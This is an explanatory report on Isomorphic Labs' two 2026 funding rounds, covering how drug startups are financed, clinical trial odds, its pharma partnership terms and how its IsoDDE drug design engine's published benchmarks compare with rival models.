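# Isomorphic Labs' two 2026 funding rounds, the largest in biotech that year, and the turmoil in the AI industry

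## How drug startups are funded, and how Isomorphic Labs began

Isomorphic Labs is a London company that designs drugs with artificial intelligence. Demis Hassabis, who also leads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, founded it in 2021 inside Alphabet, Google's parent company. On 12 May 2026 the company announced that it had raised $2.1 billion from investors (Isomorphic Labs, 2026), and on 17 November it announced another $5 billion. *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026), a report for the trade publication BioPharma Dive, ranked these as the year's two largest cash infusions in biotech.

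That makes $7.1 billion in a little over six months, for a company that has not yet tested a drug in people. When it announced the November round, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported only preclinical results, which come from laboratory and animal work done before human trials. In May the trade site BioSpace noted that the company had not yet disclosed any molecule from its pipeline. Drug investors rarely commit this much money so early, because of how drug startups are funded and how often drugs fail.

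### Paying for a company with nothing to sell

A young drug company spends money for a decade or more before it has a product to sell. Banks rarely lend against a molecule that will probably fail, so the company raises money by selling shares. The founders usually begin with seed money, often a few million dollars, to check whether the idea works. If it does, the company sells new shares to venture capital firms, which invest in private companies on behalf of pension funds, university endowments and other investors. Each of these sales is called a venture round, and the rounds are lettered in order, starting with Series A and then Series B. A round of $100 million or more is called a megaround.

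Every round implies a price for the whole company, its valuation. Suppose investors agree that a startup is worth $300 million before the deal, which is the pre-money valuation, and put in $100 million. The company is now worth $400 million post-money, and the new investors own a quarter of it. If the startup could have waited until a good trial result had lifted its pre-money valuation to $900 million, the same $100 million would have cost it only a tenth. So founders tend to raise enough to reach the next result and then go back to investors with a higher price. (Isomorphic Labs has not disclosed its valuation, so outsiders can't do this sum for its own rounds.)

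Large pharmaceutical companies are another source of money. They have cash and departments that run clinical trials, and they constantly need new drugs to replace those whose patents run out. A pharma partner typically makes an upfront payment and promises larger milestone payments, which it owes only if the work reaches set goals. It may also promise royalties, a percentage of sales if a drug gets to market. In exchange, the startup gives the partner part of the rights to the drug instead of shares in the company.

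Venture funds have to return money to their own backers, usually after about ten years, so they also need a way to sell their stakes in startups. A startup can list on a stock exchange, which lets early investors sell their shares to the public, or a bigger company can buy it. Both are much easier once the startup has data from patients.

Ollin Biosciences followed the usual order. In June 2026 it raised $330 million to pay for pivotal trials, the late-stage studies on which regulators base approval. *Ollin refuels with $330M to back pivotal tests of Vabysmo challenger* (Jensen, 2026) reported that the money arrived just after a head-to-head study in which Ollin's eye drug showed certain advantages over Roche's. Ollin had licensed the drug from a developer in China rather than inventing it, but a result in patients was enough to raise one of the largest venture rounds of the year. The round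 was about a fifteenth of what Isomorphic Labs raised in November.

Ordinary rounds are smaller still. Wu, Fidler and colleagues (2024), who track them for BioPharma Dive in *Biotech startups are built on venture capital. Track funding rounds here*, singled out one unusually busy week in which five private companies raised a total of $450 million.

In 2026 investors favored late-stage drugs, if anything, more than usual. Wu (2026) described a slowdown in funding for young Massachusetts companies with the "riskiest science" in *Young startups miss out on biotech venture funding rebound, MassBio says*. In May BioSpace reported that funding had been shifting towards later-stage drugs for at least a year, as investors grew more averse to risk. Capital was still available, according to BioSpace's *5 largest VC rounds of H1 2026* (2026), but it had become "far more discerning about where it goes".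 The pressure extended to platform companies, which investors value mainly for a method that could yield many drugs. Ben Zercher, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told BioSpace that the previous two years had pushed AI drug developers "away from platform promises and toward clinical specificity". Isomorphic Labs, which is about as pure a platform company as exists, still raised more than any other platform company.

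### What the trials test, and how many drugs pass

A drug project starts with a target, usually a protein whose activity contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that attaches to the target and changes what it does. They then make and test variants, often thousands, until one has the potency and other properties needed in a drug candidate. Isomorphic Labs told a UK parliamentary committee in written evidence that the industry takes six years on average to get from identifying a target to finding a potential candidate, and that AI can cut this to months.

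Preclinical tests in cells and animals then check for toxic effects and help set a safe starting dose. If these go well, the company asks a regulator for permission to begin trials. This step can be quick. Isomorphic Labs noted that the UK's new trial regulations, in effect from April 2026, include a 14-day assessment route for Phase 1 trials.

Phase 1 tests mainly for safety, in a few dozen people who are often healthy volunteers. (Cancer drugs usually go straight to patients.) Phase 2 looks for early signs of benefit in perhaps a hundred or a few hundred patients. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a large group, sometimes thousands of people. The company then submits its data to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether to approve the drug.

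*Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021) is a standard reference for the odds at each step. The trade group BIO and two data firms followed about 9,700 drug programmes for it. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) estimates what companies spend on each trial phase. The table combines the two, and its last column is calculated from the success rates.

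| Stage | Average duration | Average spending per drug in that phase (2013 dollars) | Chance of moving on | Chance of approval, from the start of this stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | $25 million | 52.0% | 7.9% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | $59 million | 28.9% | 15.1% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | $255 million | 57.8% | 52.4% |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | – | 90.6% | 90.6% |

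A drug has to pass every stage, so the chances multiply:

0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 ≈ 0.079

About one in thirteen drugs that enter Phase 1 is eventually approved. Drugs are most likely to fail in Phase 2, which is usually the first real test of whether acting on the target helps patients. A drug has a 15% chance of approval when it starts Phase 2 and a 52% chance once it passes. Phase 3 then costs over four times as much as Phase 2. These odds and costs explain rounds like Ollin's. An investor who waits for the Phase 2 result pays more per share but avoids most of the failures.

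It also explains the appeal of a platform. If a method produces ten drugs that enter Phase 1, each with a 7.9% chance of approval, the chance that at least one is approved is about 56%. But this assumes that the ten succeed or fail independently. If the method has a systematic flaw, such as repeatedly producing molecules that look excellent in a computer but are toxic in people, the drugs will tend to fail together, and having ten of them will reduce the risk much less.

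Success rates vary widely around these averages. The BIO study found that cancer drugs entering Phase 1 had a 5.3% chance of approval, and cancer is one of the two fields in which Isomorphic Labs is developing its own drugs. Drugs supported by human genetic evidence are more than 2.5 times as likely to succeed in trials, according to research cited by Isomorphic Labs. That finding concerns the choice of target. A program that designs better molecules should save time before the trials and might prevent some safety failures, but it can't by itself make a drug work if the protein it targets turns out not to matter in the disease.

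DiMasi and colleagues estimated the total cost at $2.6 billion per approved drug, in 2013 dollars. The three trial phases for a single drug account for only about $340 million in the table. The rest is the cost of preclinical work, failed drugs, and the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. Without that forgone return, the figure is $1.4 billion. Critics have complained for years that the estimate rests on confidential data from ten companies. *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market, 2009–2018* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020) used public filings and found a median of about $1 billion, including the cost of capital. At $1.4 billion in cash per success, $7.1 billion would pay for about five approved drugs. That sum is enormous for a company at this stage, but not absurd for one that plans to take many drugs through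 trials.

Discovery takes six years and trials and review average another 10.5, so a typical drug takes more than sixteen years to go from target to approval. By that standard, a company founded in 2021 is not late if it has nothing in trials in 2026, particularly since it had to build its models first. But the company itself has talked of months, which is a stricter standard.

### AlphaFold and the founding inside Alphabet

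Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does and where a drug could attach to it. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicted the shape from the amino acid sequence alone, often about as accurately as an experiment. *Science* named this work its 2021 breakthrough of the year, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

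Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs the year after that result. Bloomberg's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026) gave its purpose as commercialising AlphaFold, but the company needed more than AlphaFold 2 to build a business, because DeepMind had published the code and made the predictions free to everyone, including rival drug companies.

Isomorphic Labs also faced a scientific gap because, as it acknowledges on its website, "a structure prediction is not a medicine". A drug has to change what its target does, leave similar molecules in the body alone, and safely alter the course of a disease. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins by themselves, so it was little help in predicting how a drug would bind to one.

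AlphaFold 3 closed part of this gap. Isomorphic Labs developed it with Google DeepMind (Isomorphic Labs, 2025), and they released it in May 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, the compact chemical compounds that make up most pills. A chemist can use such a model to see where a candidate drug might bind to its target before anyone has made the compound. How tightly the drug binds, called its binding affinity, is a separate question. The company built its unreleased drug design engine, IsoDDE, to answer that question, among other things.

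Isomorphic Labs' ties to DeepMind therefore go beyond its origins. The two organisations share a chief executive and have built models together. When the company signed its first pharma partner in January 2024, Hassabis said it was bringing its own technology, the next generation of AlphaFold, and "access to massive computing power" to the work. In the same announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2024) described itself as an autonomous subsidiary with its own dedicated resources. Very few biotech startups begin with a parent that can supply a Nobel-winning model and the computers to run its successors, and Isomorphic Labs went more than three years without raising money from outside investors.

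Isomorphic Labs has two lines of business. In partnered programmes, a large drug company picks the targets and Isomorphic Labs designs molecules against them. The partner pays something at the start and generally covers the cost of the trials, and in return it keeps most of the profit from any drug that works. In wholly owned programmes, which BioSpace reported are in oncology and immunology, Isomorphic Labs chooses the target and keeps the drug and all of the profit. It also has to fund every stage in the table above, which accounts for most of its need for billions.

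### The pharma partnerships and their terms

On 7 January 2024 the company announced two partnerships at once. Eli Lilly agreed to pay $45 million upfront for work on small molecules against several targets, which it did not name. According to Isomorphic Labs, Lilly could owe up to $1.7 billion more in milestone payments, plus royalties that rise to low double-digit percentages of net sales. (The headline of the same announcement gives $1.7 billion as the value of the whole deal, while the text says that this sum excludes the upfront payment. The difference is too small to matter here.)

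Novartis agreed to pay $37.5 million upfront for small molecules against three undisclosed targets. It would also fund some of the research costs, pay up to $1.2 billion in milestones, and owe royalties ranging from mid-single-digit to low double-digit percentages, according to *Isomorphic Labs Announces Strategic Multi-Target Research Collaboration with Novartis* (2024) by Goodwin, the law firm that advised Isomorphic Labs.

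Isomorphic Labs (2024) announced that the two deals together could be worth nearly $3 billion, before royalties. The upfront payments came to $82.5 million, less than 3% of that. The rest, apart from the research costs that Novartis covers, depends on events that may never happen.

A later agreement with Merck, described in Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026), follows the normal industry pattern of tying payments to research, development, regulatory and commercial milestones. A research milestone might fall due when a molecule meets an agreed specification, and a development milestone when the first patient in a trial receives a dose. Regulatory milestones come with approval, and commercial ones, often the largest, come only when annual sales pass some threshold. Each payment depends on all the earlier steps having gone well. The partner can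 also usually drop a programme for reasons unrelated to the science, such as a change of strategy or a rival's better drug.

The odds in the table allow a rough estimate of what such a promise is worth. If Novartis took a drug against each of its three targets into Phase 1, and owed a third of the $1.2 billion on each drug's approval, the expected payment would be 7.9% of $1.2 billion, or about $95 million, most of it arriving a decade later. The real schedule is confidential and differs from this one. Some money comes earlier and with better odds, some comes only after years of strong sales, and many projects never reach Phase 1. Still, $95 million is probably closer to the value of the promise than $1.2 billion is.

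So the headline figures are weak evidence of how much the partners believed in the technology. A big drug company can sign a deal of this kind and lose only tens of millions of dollars if nothing comes of it. Better evidence came in February 2025, a year later, when Isomorphic Labs (2025) announced that the partnership with Novartis, which had by then seen the work from the inside, would take on up to three more programmes on the same financial terms. In Isomorphic Labs' *Ambitious challenges demand pioneering collaborations*, Fiona Marshall, Novartis's president of biomedical research, praised the exploration of chemical territory beyond the reach of traditional methods. The renewal is stronger evidence than her praise, because partners tend to compliment each other in public. It shows that Novartis liked the molecules it saw in the laboratory, but no patient had taken one.

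Johnson & Johnson joined on 20 January 2026. Its agreement covers several targets and includes both small molecules and biologics, which are larger medicines such as antibodies. Isomorphic Labs (2026) said that it makes the predictions and designs on computers, while Johnson & Johnson runs the laboratory experiments and develops the programmes further.

Merck, which trades as MSD outside the United States and Canada, became the fourth partner on 19 November 2026, two days after the $5 billion round, in a deal covering one cancer target. Merck supplies data for the design engine and takes responsibility for everything after the design, from preclinical development to manufacturing and sales. It also agreed to an upfront payment, whose size neither company disclosed. Morningstar reported that Isomorphic Labs may choose to pay part of the development costs in exchange for higher royalties. An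 ordinary startup would struggle to use this option, since it signs with a partner because it can't afford trials. Isomorphic Labs has billions in the bank, so it could buy back a larger share of a drug that is going well.

### The first outside investors

By early 2025 the company had two pharma partners and had helped develop AlphaFold 3, but it had no drug in trials. On 31 March Isomorphic Labs (2025) announced its first external funding round, of $600 million. Thrive Capital, a New York venture firm, led the round. Alphabet, which had funded the company until then, put in more money, and its venture arm, GV, also invested. Thrive was the only investor named in the announcement from outside Alphabet. The company called this an external round, but it took the place of a Series A, since the next round was the Series B.

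The $600 million was about seven times what Lilly and Novartis had paid upfront, and nearly twice what Ollin, which had run a head-to-head trial, would raise the following year. So by 2025 investors were already funding Isomorphic Labs on terms that had little to do with clinical results. Counting this round, the company had raised $7.7 billion by November 2026, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Thrive led the $2.1 billion round thirteen months after its first investment.

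## February 2026: the drug design engine and its published tests

The best public evidence about the company's technology is Isomorphic Labs' *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), a 27-page technical report published on 10 February, three months before the first of the year's two rounds. It gives test results for IsoDDE, the set of models the company uses to design drugs. The tests cover four kinds of prediction: how a molecule sits in a protein, how an antibody attaches to its target, how tightly a drug binds, and where on a protein a drug could bind. Isomorphic Labs ran the tests itself and has not released IsoDDE, so no independent team can repeat them.

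Most of the scores below appeared in *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*, a trade magazine's account of the report's first version. *OriDynamics* (2026), a paper on how proteins move, cites a second version.

### How a molecule sits in its target

Chemists call a drug's position and orientation in the protein its pose, and they use it to decide how to change the molecule. If there is empty space next to one end of the molecule, a slightly larger group there may bind more tightly. If an atom points out into the surrounding water, the chemist can probably alter it without weakening the binding, perhaps to make the drug dissolve more easily. Chemists traditionally find the pose by crystallising the protein with the drug inside it and then using X-rays, which is slow and sometimes fails. AlphaFold 3 and its successors instead predict the pose from the protein's sequence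 and the drug's chemical formula by folding the two together, which researchers call co-folding.

These models learn from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimentally determined structures. The archive has thousands of structures from a few popular protein families and none for many other proteins, so a model can do well on an ordinary test largely because its training data included something similar. In 2025 Škrinjar and colleagues published a benchmark, Runs N' Poses, to test how well models perform without similar examples to draw on. It contains 2,600 high-resolution pairs of a protein and a ligand (any molecule that binds to a protein, such as a drug), according to *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026). Each pair has a score from 0 to 100 for its similarity to the closest known example. A prediction normally counts as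 a success if the ligand's atoms are on average within 2 ångströms (a little more than the length of a chemical bond) of their true positions and the contacts with the protein are also right.

In the least familiar group, with similarity scores of 0 to 20, IsoDDE succeeded on 50% of the pairs and AlphaFold 3 on 23.3%. The company's claim of more than doubled accuracy comes from this group, and the average improvement is considerably smaller. On FoldBench, a more general benchmark, IsoDDE got 76.0% of protein–ligand pairs right and AlphaFold 3 got 64.9%, so IsoDDE had about a third fewer failures.

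The hard group probably matters more to a drug company, though, because chemists already have plenty of structures for well-studied proteins and need the most help with unfamiliar ones. Isomorphic Labs (2026) gave an example from this group in the article accompanying the report. A molecule blocks NKG2D, a receptor on immune cells, by wedging into a pocket between the receptor's two halves. The pocket is closed when the molecule is absent, so a chemist looking at the empty protein would not see it. IsoDDE predicted the bound structure correctly and AlphaFold 3 did not.

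### How an antibody grips its target

Many newer medicines are antibodies, large proteins that recognise other molecules. An antibody holds its target, the antigen, mainly with a few flexible loops. The most variable loop, CDR-H3, is the hardest to predict. Related sequences from other species help models predict the shapes of ordinary proteins, but they are of little use for CDR-H3 because the body makes it by shuffling and editing pieces of genes.

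Researchers grade these predictions with DockQ, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of true contacts that the prediction reproduces with how far the parts are out of place. A score above 0.23 means the antibody is in roughly the right place, and a score above 0.8 means the details are right too. On FoldBench, IsoDDE scored above 0.23 on 75.6% of antibody–antigen pairs, compared with 47.9% for AlphaFold 3.

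Isomorphic Labs also assembled a harder set of 334 complexes with little resemblance to the training data, and applied the higher threshold. IsoDDE passed on 39% of them, AlphaFold 3 on 17%, and Boltz-2, an open model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on 2%. The company advertised this as a 19.8-fold improvement on Boltz-2, but that figure is high mainly because Boltz-2 does very badly on antibodies, so the 2.3-fold improvement on AlphaFold 3 is more informative. IsoDDE also placed the backbone of the CDR-H3 loop within 2 ångströms in 70% of cases, against 58% for AlphaFold 3 and 43% for Boltz-2.

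More computing raised the scores further. A co-folding model starts from random noise, so each run with a new random seed gives a slightly different structure, and the model ranks the results. With 1,000 seeds, IsoDDE got 59% of the complexes past the higher threshold and 84% of the loops right. Running that many seeds routinely takes a lot of computing, but an antibody programme may depend on a single structure, and Alphabet has the computers to do it.

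### How tightly a drug binds

A correct pose does not show how strongly the molecule holds on. Chemists express binding affinity as a dissociation constant, K<sub>d</sub>, the drug concentration at which half of the protein molecules have a drug attached. A lower K<sub>d</sub> means tighter binding. It is related to the energy that binding releases:

ΔG = RT ln K<sub>d</sub>

Here R is the gas constant and T the temperature. At room temperature, an energy error of only about 1.4 kilocalories per mole, less than 2% of the energy of a bond between two carbon atoms, makes the calculated K<sub>d</sub> wrong by a factor of ten.

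The most trusted way to calculate affinity is a physical simulation, free energy perturbation (FEP). In its usual form it compares two similar molecules, A and B. The computer gradually turns A into B while it sits in the protein, then does the same in water, and takes the difference:

ΔΔG = ΔG(A→B in the protein) − ΔG(A→B in water)

The result is how much more tightly B binds than A. No chemist could carry out this transformation in a laboratory, but that doesn't matter because the energy difference depends only on the start and end points. The drawback is that a simulation needs careful expert setup, a good structure of the protein with a drug bound to it, and many hours of GPU time for each prediction, as *STORM* (Pandit, Koodli and colleagues, 2026) explained.

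Isomorphic Labs compared IsoDDE with FEP+, a widely used commercial version of the method, by the correlation (Pearson's r) between predicted and measured affinities. A value of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measurements, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. IsoDDE scored 0.85 to FEP+'s 0.78 on a benchmark named FEP+ 4, and 0.73 to 0.72 on OpenFE. On data from the blind prediction contest CASP16, IsoDDE scored 0.75 and the next best method 0.65, with no figure for FEP+. AlphaFold 3 has no scores here because it does not predict affinity.

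The company wrote that IsoDDE is more accurate than physics-based methods. But FEP+ 4 covers only four proteins. The two methods are practically tied on OpenFE, which has 58 series of related molecules and 39 proteins, by the count in Genesis Molecular AI's *RUBY* (2026). A tie would still be very useful, because IsoDDE does not need an experimental structure and the company puts its time and cost at a fraction of a simulation's. A chemist who can simulate only a few dozen molecules could rank thousands with a fast model before deciding which to make.

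### Hidden pockets

Many proteins that contribute to disease have no drug because nobody has found where a small molecule could bind to them. Some have cryptic pockets, which open only when a suitable molecule binds. Isomorphic Labs tested whether IsoDDE could find binding sites from the protein's sequence alone.

For this test, the model ranks the protein's amino acids by how likely each is to touch a ligand. The score is roughly the average share of correct picks going down the list, with 1 for a perfect ranking. IsoDDE scored 0.75 and P2Rank, a common open-source tool, scored 0.51. On cryptic pockets, they scored 0.17 and 0.10. Scores tend to fall when there are fewer correct answers to find, so the drop from 0.75 to 0.17 exaggerates the difference in skill. Still, at 0.17 most of the picks are wrong. Isomorphic Labs described its pocket finding as approaching the performance of laboratory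 techniques such as fragment soaking, in which scientists soak protein crystals in small molecules to see where the molecules stick. IsoDDE's score on cryptic pockets suggests that this is not yet true of the hardest pockets to find.

The company's main example was cereblon, a protein that helps cells tag damaged proteins for destruction. Thalidomide and related cancer drugs bind to a pocket on cereblon, and for about fifteen years scientists believed this pocket was the main way to drug the protein. Early in 2026 Dippon and colleagues reported experiments that revealed a second, cryptic pocket elsewhere on it. IsoDDE located both pockets from cereblon's sequence alone. When the company supplied the two ligands, IsoDDE placed each in its pocket, to within 0.12 and 0.33 ångströms of the experimental positions.

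That is extremely accurate, and a company would want such a tool because a new pocket can mean a new kind of drug for an old target. The example is weaker as a test because the familiar pocket appears in many public structures, so only the second is a real challenge, and because the company chose the example after the experimenters had found the answer. It would be more convincing if IsoDDE predicted an unknown pocket and a laboratory then confirmed it. Isomorphic Labs' president, Max Jaderberg, told Endpoints News, in an article carried by Patsnap Synapse, that the engine's capabilities "literally unlock new targets", but the company has not named any.

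### What the company kept back

DeepMind gave AlphaFold 2 away but at first restricted access to AlphaFold 3's code, and IsoDDE is fully proprietary (Buntz, 2026, *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*). The technical report contains very little about the engine's architecture or how the company trained it. It gives a cutoff date for the training data but does not identify the data.

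Outside scientists were impressed and frustrated. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’*, which first appeared in *Nature*, Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University judged IsoDDE a major advance on the scale of a new AlphaFold. He was especially struck by the results on unfamiliar molecules, and thought the company must have done "something pretty novel". But he complained that "we know nothing of the details". He is building open versions of AlphaFold, so he has reason to want those details, but he also knows better than most how hard the problem is.

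Diego del Alamo, a computational biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, wrote that Isomorphic Labs had tried hard to form partnerships with drug companies and possibly to get access to their private structures, so outsiders "don't know how impactful that extra data is". This matters most for the headline 50% result, because Runs N' Poses measures similarity against public structures. If IsoDDE had also learned from private ones, a pair could look unfamiliar by the benchmark's measure and still resemble something in its training data. The 50% would then partly reflect better data rather than a better ability to generalise. That might be just as useful to a drug company, but a rival with its own archive of structures could copy it more easily.

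Jaderberg called the models "profoundly different" from other efforts and attributed the results to computing, data and algorithms. He also told *Nature* that the company had built other versions of IsoDDE with different data sources, including some for its partners, so it remains unclear what data went into the version in the report. A colleague, Michael Schaarschmidt, listed public data, synthetic data and data that the company would try to license. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubted that private data had been essential, because his own team was still making large gains with public data.

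### Rivals since February

The first challenge came within a day, from Deep Origin (2026), a company that sells drug discovery software. It congratulated Isomorphic Labs on "catching up" with results on Runs N' Poses that Deep Origin's chief executive had presented at a conference the previous August. This was a rival's press release, so it is not strong evidence that IsoDDE was behind.

In July 2026 the OpenDDE project published an open model with its code, trained weights and a description of the training data. Aureka AI Research's *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) claims accuracy at IsoDDE's level. Its published comparisons are on antibodies, where the model succeeded on 70.0% of FoldBench complexes, well above AlphaFold 3's 47.9% in Isomorphic Labs' test but below IsoDDE's 75.6%. The developers acknowledged a remaining gap, and OpenDDE does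 not yet predict affinity. But they closed most of the gap between AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE on antibodies in five months with public data, which supports Corso's view, at least for antibodies. They also found that the model often produces a good structure but fails to rank it first. Choosing the best attempt each time, which requires already knowing the answer, would raise the success rate to 81.9%.

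Rivals caught up faster on affinity. Valence Labs (2026) released Nesso-1, an open model that beats Boltz-2 on every benchmark Valence reported and runs more than ten times as fast. In November, Genesis Molecular AI released Ruby, a proprietary model. The table gives correlations between predicted and measured affinity; Genesis compiled most of them.

| Benchmark | FEP+ (physics) | Boltz-2 (2025, open) | IsoDDE (February 2026) | Nesso-1 (summer 2026, open) | Ruby (November 2026) |
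| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEP+ 4 (4 proteins) | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| OpenFE (39 proteins) | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 | – | 0.74 |
| CASP16 (2 proteins) | – | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Ruby's lead over IsoDDE is one or two hundredths, which is too small to mean much, especially since Genesis had no predictions for individual molecules from IsoDDE and so could not calculate the margin of error. Pandit and colleagues, a Stanford team, refused to make the comparison at all. Without knowing IsoDDE's training data, they argued, nobody can tell whether a difference in scores comes from the model or the data. That is right as a matter of science. An investor or a drug company may care less about where the accuracy comes from, but for them too, IsoDDE's published affinity scores no longer stand out. Dubach, in *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds*, had guessed after the February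 report that the company had perhaps 18 to 24 months before the field caught up. On these benchmarks it took nine. (Isomorphic Labs has presumably improved its engine since then, but it has not published newer scores.)

STORM, the Stanford team's own model, consists of 15 small neural networks that use no three-dimensional structure. They learned from 1.7 million past measurements which kinds of molecules tend to bind which kinds of proteins. STORM did about as well as Boltz-2 on all three benchmarks in the table and ran over 100,000 times as fast. So a model can get a respectable score on these benchmarks without representing how a drug fits into a pocket. IsoDDE scores considerably higher, and its accuracy held up for molecules with little chemical similarity to known ones, so it has probably learned more than these general binding tendencies, though the correlations alone don't prove it.

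Public benchmarks also make these models look better than they are in practice. Genesis Molecular AI tested several of them on five active drug programmes it runs with the drug company Incyte, using 22,036 measurements from biochemical and cell tests. The correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.59 for Ruby, compared with at least 0.74 on every benchmark in the table, and 0.45 for Boltz-2. Ruby's predictions therefore account for only about a third of the variation between molecules. When Genesis adjusted Ruby with earlier results from the same tests, the correlation rose to 0.70, though the predictions were still typically off by a factor of about three. Valence Labs likewise described prediction on real medicinal chemistry as challenging for both Nesso-1 and Boltz-2. Isomorphic Labs must know how IsoDDE performs on its own programmes, but it has published no comparable results.

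### From binding to benefit

Suppose that IsoDDE predicted every pose and affinity perfectly. Most of the ways in which a drug can fail would remain.

A molecule may bind tightly without changing what the protein does. If it does block the protein in a test tube, it still has to get into cells, and from the gut or a vein to the right tissue, before the liver breaks it down. The share of target proteins with a drug attached depends on the free drug concentration C around them as well as on affinity:

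share occupied = C / (C + K<sub>d</sub>)

A drug with a K<sub>d</sub> of 1 nanomolar occupies 91% of its target at a concentration of 10 nanomolar. Binding ten times as tightly would raise this to 99%, which may make little difference. But if only a hundredth of the original drug reaches the tumour, occupancy falls to 9%. Chemists therefore spend years balancing affinity against solubility, absorption and breakdown in the body, and a change that improves one often worsens another.

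A drug must also be safe. It might bind by accident to some of the thousands of other proteins in the body, and hitting the intended target can itself do harm. Thalidomide, for example, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children by binding cereblon, the same protein its relatives bind to treat a blood cancer. Even a perfect model of how the drug fits into its binding pocket would not have revealed this danger.

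Even a perfect molecule fails if its target matters too little in the disease, and none of the four published tests measures how much a target matters. Dubach cites an early analysis in which AI-discovered drugs passed Phase 1 more often than other drugs but passed Phase 2 only about as often. One would expect this pattern if AI improves molecules more than it improves the choice of target.

Better modelling could reasonably be expected to help drugs succeed in patients. An engine that can predict binding to one protein can in principle check a candidate against hundreds of others, which should catch some side effects before anyone makes the molecule. New pockets could also let chemists attack targets that had seemed impossible to drug but have strong genetic evidence behind them, and drugs against such targets succeed more often. Dubach considered it plausible but unproven that this kind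 of modelling would eventually raise success rates in patients. He quotes Hassabis as saying that drug design would need "half a dozen more breakthroughs" as large as AlphaFold.

### What the company reported in the autumn

In a review of the company's first five years, Jaderberg later described how it uses the engine. 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻”* (2026), an excited article from a Chinese technology outlet, covered the review on 3 October. A conventional search begins with a fixed library of between 100,000 and a billion compounds, which machines test against the target over months or years. IsoDDE instead generates new molecules, scores them with its models and evolves the best ones, which Jaderberg said takes days. He illustrated this with a chart for one programme, identified only as "Target D".

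According to the article, the engine searches a space of 10<sup>60</sup> possible molecules. Checking them all at a billion molecules a second would take more than 10<sup>43</sup> years, so the engine must be examining a minute fraction of them, guided by its own predictions. The search can only be as good as those predictions. The days cover the computer work. Chemists still have to make and test the molecules, and the article reported that laboratory experiments had confirmed some of the designs, including ones that act through new mechanisms or bind in previously unknown pockets.

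In its announcement of 17 November, Isomorphic Labs added that "proprietary agents", AI systems that reason about biology, now work alongside the prediction models. It described the preclinical results in its own programmes and its partners' as positive. Preclinical results can range from a molecule that blocks a protein in a dish to one that shrinks tumours in mice at a safe dose, and getting from the first to the second takes several years. The company did not say what kind of results it had, named no molecule or target, and gave no measurements.

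## January to June 2026: biotech funding recovers and Isomorphic raises $2.1 billion

Three months after Isomorphic Labs published its test results, it was close to raising more than $2 billion. The timing was good because biotech investors had started spending freely again after a long slump.

Drug startups boomed during the pandemic. Venture investors put about $45 billion into them in 2021 and half as much in 2023, according to J.P. Morgan's *Q2 2026 Biopharma Licensing and Venture Report* (2026), which draws on the deal database DealForma. Few startups could raise money on the stock market in the meantime, which made venture funds choosier even about companies they already owned. A recovery in early 2024 did not last. Most of the biotechs that went public that year lost about 70% of their value within eighteen months, according to figures from the investment bank TD Cowen reported in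 *Quarterly biotech funding continues upward in Q2 of 2026 trend* (Blotnick, 2026). Consultants told S&P Global that investors then became slower and more cautious because of drug-price reforms, upheaval at regulators and pressure on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's basic medical research. The industry lost 219 companies in four years, according to a study by the accounting firm EY reported by BioSpace.

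J.P. Morgan's figures show the fall and the partial recovery. The first-half column adds up its quarterly totals.

| Year | Venture funding, January–June | Venture funding, full year | Venture rounds | Biotech listings in New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | $24.8 billion | about $45 billion | 803 | 99 |
| 2022 | $17.6 billion | $28.1 billion | 564 | 17 |
| 2023 | $12.1 billion | $22.8 billion | 465 | 13 |
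| 2024 | $13.7 billion | $26.5 billion | 461 | 19 |
| 2025 | $13.8 billion | $29.1 billion | 505 | 9 |
| 2026 | $16.3 billion | – | 235 (half-year) | 13 (half-year) |

### How large the recovery was

BioPharma Dive (2026) counted at least 68 biotech companies that together raised more than $9.1 billion in the first half of 2026, its highest first-half figure since early 2022. About 76% of the money came in megarounds.

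BioPharma Dive counts a round only if at least one of 26 venture firms took part, so this count covers only part of the market. It chose the 26 by comparing several lists of the most active biotech investors and dropping firms that were mainly crossover investors, which put money into both private and listed companies. A startup that raised all its money from technology funds or governments would not appear, however large the round. The database begins on 1 January 2022, so it can't be used to compare 2026 with the boom.

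The count includes Isomorphic Labs. BioPharma Dive noted that the company's $2.1 billion round had partly inflated the total, so at least one of the 26 firms must have invested. GV, Alphabet's venture arm, is the most likely investor because it often backs young drug companies. The round made up 23% of all the money counted. The other 67 companies raised about $7.0 billion, and without Isomorphic's round, the share from megarounds drops to about 69%.

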